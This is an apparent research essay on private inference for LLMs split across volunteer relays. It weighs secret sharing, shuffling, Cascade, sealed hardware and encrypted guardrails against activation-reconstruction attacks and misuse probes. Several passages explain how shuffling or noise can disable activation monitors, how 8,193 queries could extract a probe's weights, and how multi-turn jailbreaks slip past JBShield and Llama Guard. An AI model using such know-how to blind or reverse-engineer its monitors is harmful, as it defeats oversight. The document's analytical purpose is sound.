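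Secret sharing is less extreme. The user splits each number x into two random-looking parts, a and b, that add up to x, and sends them to different servers. Matrix multiplication works on each part separately:

Wx = Wa + Wb

Neither server learns x unless the two cooperate. In effect, the user adds unlimited noise to x, and the noise cancels completely when someone sums the servers' results.

The model's nonlinear steps are difficult because the servers can't work on their own parts separately and add the results. They have to exchange many messages, and many systems replace the original functions with simpler approximations, which Thomas and colleagues note can make the answers worse. Luo and colleagues cite a method that takes 14 minutes per token on Llama-7B, about 840 times slower than normal, so a 500-token answer would take nearly five days.

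One server's share of the activations has the same random distribution whether or not the prompt is harmful, so an ordinary probe would flag the same percentage of harmful and harmless prompts. The relays could still detect harmful prompts if they ran the probe as part of the protected computation.

*LLM-Redactor* demonstrates a partial version that secret-shares only the embedding lookup, which hides the token numbers from any single server. The remaining layers run on ordinary activations, so B would receive the same vectors as before, and both its probe and its reconstruction attack would still work.

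### Shuffling

Several systems try to make private computation faster by revealing some values in shuffled order. *PermLLM* (2024) uses secret sharing for most of the model but shuffles and reveals the values at the nonlinear steps. It takes 3 seconds per token on a 6-billion-parameter model, which is 280 times faster than the method Luo and colleagues cite, although PermLLM's model is slightly smaller and the tests weren't directly comparable.

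Shuffling seems secure because there are so many possible orders. For N tokens with d numbers each, there are N! × (d!)^N ways to shuffle the tokens and the numbers within each vector, far too many to try. Thomas and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't have to work out the order at all. They adapted their token-by-token search in two ways:

- **If the tokens are out of order**, the attacker compares each candidate with every vector. Only the first token's vector can match a one-token prompt. The attacker removes it, then looks for the second token among the rest.
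- **If the numbers within each vector are out of order**, the attacker sorts both the candidate's numbers and the received ones from smallest to largest before comparing them. Shuffling doesn't change the sorted list.

With both kinds of shuffling, the attack perfectly recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts from Gemma-2-2B and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. The prompts had up to 50 tokens.

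This breaks PermLLM and two similar systems, STIP and Centaur. The STIP and Centaur papers had argued that a shuffled vector reveals less than a single weighted sum of its numbers, and that nobody could reconstruct a prompt from such sums. Thomas and colleagues showed that random weighted sums of two different vectors are also likely to differ, so even one number per token could be enough to identify the text.

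Shuffling stored keys and values has failed too. KV-Cloak shuffles blocks of the key-value cache, and a block of b entries has b! possible orders. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that submits a prompt containing one token repeated many times. This makes many of the orders look identical, so the attacker may have only b cases to distinguish, which is enough to learn how to undo the shuffling. The attack recovered which tokens a text contained, and how often each appeared, with 100% accuracy on eleven models. It also identified sensitive values on the first guess 97.5% of the time.

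The effect on a probe depends on what the system shuffles. If only the token order changes, a probe that averages the scores of all tokens or takes the highest one works normally. A probe with a ten-token window or a running memory would need retraining and might lose much of its advantage.

If the numbers within each activation vector are shuffled in a fixed order, the probe applies its weights to the wrong numbers. In STIP, the relay receives model weights shuffled to match. If the original model is public, the relay's operator could probably compare its weights with the shuffled ones, work out the order and rearrange the probe accordingly.

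Using a new shuffle for every token weakens a linear probe much more. Averaged over all possible orders, the probe's score depends only on the average of the numbers in the vector, which probably reveals little about harm. A probe trained on sorted numbers might do better, but the published work on these attacks doesn't test this. This kind of shuffling could therefore disable a monitor that uses little compute, while anyone willing to run the slower search can still recover the prompt.

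### Dividing the tokens among nodes

After breaking these systems, the same researchers proposed a different approach. The design of Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade*, gives each machine only some of the tokens. It works as follows:

1. The tokens go to several computation nodes in short runs. With eight nodes and runs of eight, the first node gets tokens 1 to 8, 65 to 72 and so on.
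2. At each layer, every node computes the queries, keys and values that attention needs for its own tokens, and sends them to separate attention nodes.
3. Each attention node compares the queries from one group of tokens with the keys from another. For each token, it returns a partial output u, the highest attention score m and a total e.
4. The computation nodes combine these partial results and run the rest of the layer on their own tokens.

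The combined attention output, before a final matrix multiplication, is:

output = Σ exp(m(k)) e(k) u(k) / Σ exp(m(k)) e(k), summing over groups k

This is the same result that one machine would get, so the answer doesn't get worse.

The gaps between runs prevent an attacker from searching one token at a time. To get from the end of one run to the first token of the next, the attacker has to guess 57 tokens at once, which with Llama 2's vocabulary means about 10^257 possibilities. Thomas and colleagues estimate that even a gap requiring three simultaneous guesses would take too much computation to search. They recommend larger gaps because a language model can often fill in small ones from context. In their tests on 200 web texts, good protection seemed to require at least eight nodes and runs of at least eight tokens.

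Each node can still read its own tokens, because it receives their embeddings at the start. Eight tokens can include someone's full name or phone number, and Thomas and colleagues advise against using Cascade alone when every token has to stay secret. Having the user run the first layers privately might not help much, since a classifier can often identify a token from its vector even deep in the model. In an open network, one person could also run all eight nodes and reconstruct the prompt.

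Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade is up to 100 times faster than cryptographic methods and sends over 150 times less data. Cascade would still be slow on a volunteer network, because data has to travel to the attention nodes and back at every layer. For Llama 2 70B, that means 160 trips per token. At the 10-millisecond average delay in the Parallax tests, the trips alone would take 1.6 seconds per token. With eight groups of tokens, the attention nodes would also have to handle 36 pairs of groups.

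Cascade should hinder a probe much less than it hinders an attacker. Each vector is the same as it would be without Cascade, and attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, including those held by other nodes. A node can therefore calculate the usual probe score for each of its own tokens.

A node working alone could still miss a short request. A run of 20 harmful tokens falls on three or four of the eight nodes, so a given node receives part of it only 42% of the time. Later tokens may carry some trace of the request, but probably a weaker one. The nodes could fix this by sharing their highest scores and using the maximum. A probe like Iris would have to pass its running state to the next node every eight tokens, which would be slow for long prompts.

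### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware, which a relay could use to prove that it ran a probe, can also stop the machine's owner from reading the data inside. The probe still runs on the real activations, so its result stays the same. Fang and colleagues use sealed hardware in PlanetServe for sensitive requests.

PlanetServe also encrypts each prompt and sends it in pieces along different routes, so the computers that pass it on can't read it. The machine that runs the model still has to decrypt the prompt, so it needs sealed hardware as well. Similarly, encrypting the connections between relays stops eavesdroppers but not B's operator.

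Dong and colleagues recommend sealed hardware as something operators can use immediately, and advise protecting the whole model instead of a few layers. If node B is sealed and node C isn't, C's operator receives ordinary activations and can reconstruct the prompt from them. Dong and colleagues also suggest further obfuscation inside the sealed area, because the hardware's owner may still infer something from side channels such as timing.

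The owner of a sealed relay can't attach an ordinary probe to it, because that would require reading the activations. Monitoring is possible only if the sealed program includes a probe, so whoever chooses the program decides whether requests are screened. For a network that can afford the data-centre cards, sealing the relays is the most practical way to hide prompts from them.

### The missing experiment

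Qu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues measured how their protections affected reconstruction and the model's answers, but neither group tested a misuse probe. The effects on probes described here are therefore mostly predictions, and testing them would require measuring a probe and an attack on the same protected activations:

1. Record activations from a public model at a relay's layers, using labelled harmful and harmless conversations.
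2. Apply a protection at several strengths.
3. Run the protected activations through the remaining layers and measure the quality of the answers.
4. Retrain the probe on protected activations and measure its recall at a fixed false positive rate.
5. Attack the same activations and count the tokens and names recovered.

The researchers have to adapt the attack to the protection. If the protection adds noise, they could loosen the matching rule in the token search and train a classifier on noisy vectors. Otherwise, they might mistake the weakness of one attack for real privacy, as someone could have done with Dong and colleagues' optimisation method.

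A test set with about 250 harmful conversations would be enough to measure a recall of 80% to within five percentage points, and about 4,200 harmless ones would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.3 points. Noise seems unlikely to work well, since it degraded the answers before it degraded reconstruction in both sets of experiments. Cascade is a better candidate because it leaves the answers unchanged, so researchers could vary the number of nodes and the length of the runs to test whether recall drops as the prompt becomes harder to recover.

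## Limiting what the monitor can learn

A linear probe for Llama 2 70B is a list of 8,193 numbers. Relay B, which runs layers 21 to 40, could use one list to find requests for weapons and others to find people who mention an illness, a religion or a political party, without changing the rest of its software. A hundred such probes would take up 1.6 MB and add about 0.005% to B's arithmetic. An operator with enough access to screen for misuse can therefore screen for almost anything else, unless something outside the probe prevents it.

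### From weapons to religion

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes already in use at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to find personal details (names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses) in messages to its AI agents. The probes read layer 12 of a 32-layer Llama model, the same relative depth as layer 30 in B's model. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages, so it trained the probes on invented ones, as a relay's operator would have to. The best probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers prompted the same model to find the details. Rakuten wanted the probes to filter out these details and protect its customers, but an operator could use the same probes to collect them.

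A prompt may state a phone number outright but only imply a person's religion or health. Qu and colleagues doubted that attackers could infer such attributes in practice, because prompts are long and often contain several values for the same attribute. Someone who asks about clinics in three cities, for example, hasn't revealed which one they live in. This is a good objection to attacks that reduce a whole prompt to one label, but B gets a vector for every token. It can therefore look for the words that concern a diagnosis, and those vectors may already encode whether the patient is the user or the user's mother. It is unclear how reliably a small probe could detect this, though it would make fewer mistakes with twenty conversations from the same person than with one.

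Common attributes are also much easier to detect reliably than rare crimes. At Iris's stricter setting, fewer than 1% of alerts are correct when one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. With the same error rates, 90% of alerts would be correct for an attribute that appears in one conversation in ten. A probe that is too inaccurate to justify banning anyone could therefore be very good at sorting users by religion.

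An operator may not have to decide in advance what to look for. In *What Do Neighbors Know?*, Sun, Tan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. Their attack takes the intermediate vector for a private image, finds public images with similar vectors and gives the captions of those images to a language model, which suggests what the private image contains. It found 109 attributes that the classifier's output didn't reveal, and for the best settings an automated check confirmed up to 97.6% of the discoveries. The test used only 160 artificial images, and one of the more vulnerable classifiers leaked extra information about only 39% of them. These results don't show what the rates would be for language models, but the method would carry over easily because B's operator could compare a user's vectors with those of public texts.

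The monitor itself may be the attacker. Dong and colleagues describe an outside auditor who is allowed to read activations for safety checks but secretly stores them and reconstructs the prompts later, even without the model's weights. A contract that allows "safety auditing only" would not stop this, and users would have no way to notice.

### One bit at a time

Several designs try to limit what the monitor's owner can learn by releasing only an alert, which is one yes-or-no answer per conversation. If the target never changes, this is very little information. At Iris's stricter setting, about 99% of the answers are no, so each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average.

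A useful design has to limit the owner's questions as well as the answers, because the protection is much weaker if the owner can keep choosing new questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish a million possibilities. An owner who could rerun stored conversations with new probes could profile someone's health, faith and politics from a few dozen answers, even if each run released at most one bit.

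The table compares four places to put the check.

| Where the check runs | Whom people must trust | What repeated alerts reveal | Who can change the target | How a wrongly flagged person can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware at the relay | The chip maker and whoever reviews the program | How often an address triggers the probe | Whoever approves new versions | Send evidence to the sealed program |
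| Encrypted computation, user holds the key | The server, to run the agreed check | Nothing to the server, but the user learns what gets refused | The server's operator | Reword the prompt, or show it to someone |
| The user's device | The user, not to remove the check | Whatever the device reports | Whoever issues software updates | Read the flagged text and choose what to disclose |
| A trusted first or last node | That node's operator, completely | Nothing beyond the text the operator already has | That node's operator | Ask the operator to reread the text |

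### Sealed hardware and signed plans

*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype for AI companies that want to monitor business customers. The company and the customer both sign a plan that lists the questions the company may ask and what it may learn from the answers. The company stores the customer's conversations encrypted, and only a program inside sealed hardware has the key. The program checks each question against the plan, rejects any that are out of scope, and releases only the agreed output for the rest. In the demonstration, the company learns what share of a user's chats are about work.

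The signed plan addresses the problem that one probe can be swapped for another. As the post points out, a classifier that looks for "bioweapon synthesis" differs from one that looks for "political affiliation" only in its description. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short paper on this approach, specifies that both sides must sign again for any change of scope.

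A relay could use the same arrangement, with B's layers and a probe inside the sealed program, but the signatures would provide less assurance. A customer can read a plan written in English, but nobody can tell from 8,193 weights whether a probe detects weapons, politics or both. Signing the probe proves that it hasn't changed since someone approved it, and the approval has to rest on tests. Outsiders could run the probe on public texts about religion, health and politics, and would notice if it flagged a third of sermons. They would probably miss a rarer target, such as the name of one local politician. Publishing the probe for such tests would also let attackers practise evading it.

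Thousands of volunteers and users can't negotiate with each other over which probes the relays should run. The client software could settle this for them by accepting only relays that prove they run a probe from a published list. The people who maintain that list would then control what the probes detect, so it matters who they are and whether users can see every change to the list.

Users also have to trust the hardware. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers this approach promising but thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't properly audit the chips. She also notes that a sealed program can send everyone's data to another server without breaking any of the hardware's protections, so the code needs as much scrutiny as the chip.

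*Auditor in a box* has the most detailed proposal for appeals. Someone whose conversation triggers a false alert can correct whatever caused it, such as a misspelling, or propose a second question that would clear them. If the monitor mistakes the name of an internal product for that of a public figure, for example, the second question could be what the name refers to. The sealed program evaluates the evidence, so no human reads the conversation. A public log records successful and failed appeals, because attackers could otherwise use the process to find out which edits get past the monitor.

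According to the post, a false alert implies that exonerating evidence exists somewhere, so a good appeals process makes it safe to use a more sensitive monitor. This seems too optimistic for individuals. A security consultant may have a contract that permits an attack on a client's network, but a novelist who asks how a character would poison someone has nothing comparable to submit. Appeals would also be very common, because nearly all alerts are false when harmful conversations are rare.

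The prototype isn't ready for this use. Anyone can sign in to the public demonstration as both parties and read each side's data, and no one has tested the prototype by trying to defeat it.

### Checks that run under encryption

Encrypting only the probe would not help at B, because B's operator needs unencrypted activations to run its layers and can read them directly. Encryption helps only if the model's layers also run on encrypted values, or if the monitor is a separate company that doesn't run the model.

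Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, put a safety check inside a fully encrypted run of Llama-3-8B. The check produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the prompt seems safe and close to 0 if it doesn't. The server then computes each token of the reply as:

reply = g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal + noise

The server can't decrypt g, so it never learns whether it sent an answer or a refusal. The noise is needed because g is never exactly 0. If g is 0.01, the reply still contains the blocked answer, scaled to a hundredth, and the user could recover it after decrypting the reply. The noise is largest when g is near 0, so it hides what remains of a blocked answer but hardly affects a permitted one.

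The encrypted checks made the same decisions as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases. Unfortunately, the check most like a relay's probe wasn't much use in either version. This check, JBShield, compares the last token's activations with two directions, one for harmful content and one for attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Min and colleagues tried it on six types of attack:

| Check | Attacks that got a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused | Extra graphics memory |
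|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | – | – |
| JBShield, on activations | 11.0% | 0.06% | about 5 GiB |
| Llama Guard, on the prompt | 7.1% | 1.83% | about 140 GiB |

JBShield blocked 23% of the attacks on average, but apparently only ones that would have failed anyway. It used the model's final layer and fixed thresholds, so these results don't rule out a better probe at an earlier layer. A linear probe would be simple to encrypt because it needs only a weighted sum and a comparison. Llama Guard did better because it is a complete second language model, which is also why it needs a lot of memory when it runs separately. Both let through more than 98% of attacks spread over several messages.

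The server's owner could use this design to censor, though not to spy on anyone. The owner supplies the check and could replace it with one that refuses questions about an election. Users would notice the refusals but couldn't tell what caused them. An attacker can try as many wordings as they like, because nobody else can count the refusals. Min and colleagues point out that the owner can't fall back on human moderators either.

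Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, studied a monitor run by a separate company. Their system, SealCall, checks actions that an AI agent is about to take, such as sending an email. It works as follows:

1. Software on the user's side turns the action and its context into a vector, 256 numbers long in the version they timed, and encrypts it.
2. The monitoring company compares the encrypted vector with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe actions.
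3. The user's software decrypts the similarity scores and blocks the action if the highest is above a threshold.

Encryption didn't change SealCall's decision on any of 380 test queries, but it increased scoring time from about 19 microseconds to 0.18 seconds. Accuracy was a bigger problem than speed. With a threshold set for 10% false alarms, SealCall found 82% of unsafe actions and blocked 15% of safe ones. A separate test used 80 scenarios, each with four versions in which the action stayed the same and only what the user had authorised changed. SealCall didn't get all four versions right in any scenario.

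The monitoring company learns nothing from SealCall, not even whether there was an alert. This makes sense for people who want protection from their own agent's mistakes. It wouldn't stop misuse, because the suspect holds the key and decides what to do with the score.

The scores would also reveal the monitor's rules. Someone who submits a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere gets back the number in that position from every unsafe example, so 256 queries reveal all sixteen examples. With a linear probe on Llama 2 70B, 8,193 queries would reveal every weight and the constant. Returning only yes or no would slow this down, and limiting queries would slow it further.

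### Leaving the check with the user

A check on the user's own device can read the prompt as text, so it can use a better classifier than any relay can, and it doesn't require the prompt to leave the device. This is also the best arrangement for appeals, because the user can see which text caused the alert and decide whether to show it to anyone. But anybody can edit open-source client software, so a network would need proof that the check ran on the real prompt. That would again require sealed hardware, but in every user's computer.

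OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose prompts the company has promised not to keep. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, an automated review works with encrypted storage that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares the content. That is more than one bit, since ten categories with three severity levels each, for example, would make almost five bits per alert.

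A business has its own reasons to act on such an alert, since the person making the harmful requests may be an employee or someone who stole a password. A full alert to a Petals client would usually just warn the suspect.

### A first or last node that everyone trusts

In the simplest design, one organisation controls the first machine in the chain, the last one, or both, and can run ordinary text filters there. *FuseFSS*, a 2026 paper on private inference, recommends checking outputs at authorised points where the system reveals its results anyway, along with logins and limits on how much each user can request. Logins and limits don't require anyone to read a prompt, and could discourage long automated attacks.

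An appeal exposes nothing new in this design because the organisation already has the text. But this also means users have no technical protection from the organisation, which can change what it looks for at any time. The design also gives one more party access to the prompt, while B and C still receive activations from which they can reconstruct it, unless they run in sealed hardware too.

If a network can't afford sealed hardware, I would still have one accountable organisation check the text rather than run separate probes at many relays. That organisation would make fewer mistakes than a dozen anonymous volunteers checking activations, and wrongly flagged users would have someone to complain to.

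### The arguments for and against monitoring

AI companies argue that serious attacks can be undetectable from any single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic expects customers to dislike this but calls it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI agrees that some risks show up only across several interactions, and built its new system partly because its existing checks for zero-retention customers cover each interaction separately.

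Private inference researchers also acknowledge the problem. *FuseFSS* notes that more efficient private inference may make abuse harder to prevent. Min and colleagues warn that when a model is fully encrypted, the people who run the server can miss even a successful attack.

Opponents mostly worry about where monitoring leads. Gloria Z thinks one of the worst ways AI governance could fail would be for people to lose their personal privacy for its sake, or with it as the excuse. People also tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a professional. Doctors don't have to let strangers scan their consultations for signs of crime, and *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that conversations with an AI doctor or lawyer deserve as much protection as those with a human one.

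Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that we don't have to choose between safety and privacy, because sealed hardware and encryption can support strong safety checks without routine human access to people's data. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, so this is partly a case for the company's own product, but the talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. In each of these cases, someone may need to look inside the system or change what it does.

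The argument based on attacks that span many requests is much weaker for a relay than for a company. B handles only some of a user's conversations, and the user can switch to another relay. To connect the requests, relays would have to pool their records under a common identifier, creating the kind of database that opponents fear.

The privacy argument against misuse probes is also weaker than it first appears, at least on today's open networks, because B's operator can already reconstruct prompts. Refusing to install a probe doesn't stop an operator who wants to snoop. But installing one would make it normal, and possibly compulsory, to inspect strangers' traffic. Operators who never wanted to look would start keeping lists of suspicious users, which governments could then request.

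### Apple's photo scanner

People have already had this argument about encrypted phones and messages. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 of its photos matched, and an employee would then check the matches before Apple reported anyone. To prevent a government from adding other targets, Apple said it would use only fingerprints that child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied.

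Critics weren't reassured. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other well-known security researchers argued that scanning on devices endangers everyone's privacy and security, and that authorities could easily extend it to other material. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers had also produced harmless images with the same fingerprints as unrelated ones. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

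Support for the idea continued after Apple's decision. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for child abuse material. Levy and Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that they had found no reason why scanning on devices couldn't be safe in many situations.

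Apple's threshold is worth copying because it makes harmless users less likely to be singled out. If an operator using Iris's stricter setting acted only after five alerts, a harmless user's chance of being singled out over 50 conversations would fall from 39% to about 1 in 7,500, assuming independent errors. However, a security engineer doing legitimate work could still trigger five alerts in a week, and someone who needs only one set of weapon instructions would never reach the threshold.

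Relay monitoring differs from Apple's plan in several ways. Some make it easier to defend, but what it has to detect makes it harder. Apple planned to search for copies of particular images, and organisations in two countries could agree on a list of those. A misuse probe has to judge the meaning of requests nobody has seen before, so it makes more mistakes, and nobody can check its target by comparing lists.

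Monitoring by a relay's operator is easier to defend than Apple's plan because of whose computer it uses. Apple would have used people's own phones to inspect them, whereas the operator inspects data on a machine they own and have lent to strangers. It seems reasonable for operators to care what their machines help produce.

An encrypted messaging service only carries messages between people. As Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains, an AI provider is often one of the two ends of the conversation, so encryption between the ends doesn't keep the content from it. A relay falls between these cases because nobody addresses messages to it, but it has to compute on them. Ordinary relay networks never offered the secrecy that scanning would take away from encrypted messages. Fully encrypted inference does, so the debate over scanning encrypted messages applies to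 it much more directly.

### What the law might require of a relay

Laws about inspecting communications predate split models, and no court appears to have decided how they apply to a relay.

American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. This duty limits even alert-only systems. *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in zero data retention for its AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI says it will still keep flagged images for manual review and reporting, even for customers whose data it otherwise doesn't retain. It is unclear whether a volunteer's relay counts as an online service under this law, or whether a high probe score counts as knowing about the material.

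American wiretap law could cause problems for operators who inspect traffic. It restricts the interception of a communication's contents, and defines contents broadly enough to include information about the communication's meaning. A harmfulness score might count as contents. The law makes exceptions for consent and for some things a service provider does to run or protect its service, so operators would be safer if the client software told users about the probe and asked them to agree.

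In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data that reveal someone's health, religion or political opinions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this can include data that reveal them only indirectly. An operator who trained a probe to infer users' religion would therefore need explicit consent or another specific legal exception, even if the probe never recovered any of the prompt's text. A probe that detects misuse infers something less sensitive, but an operator who stores the activations it reads may also be storing information about users' health, religion and political opinions.
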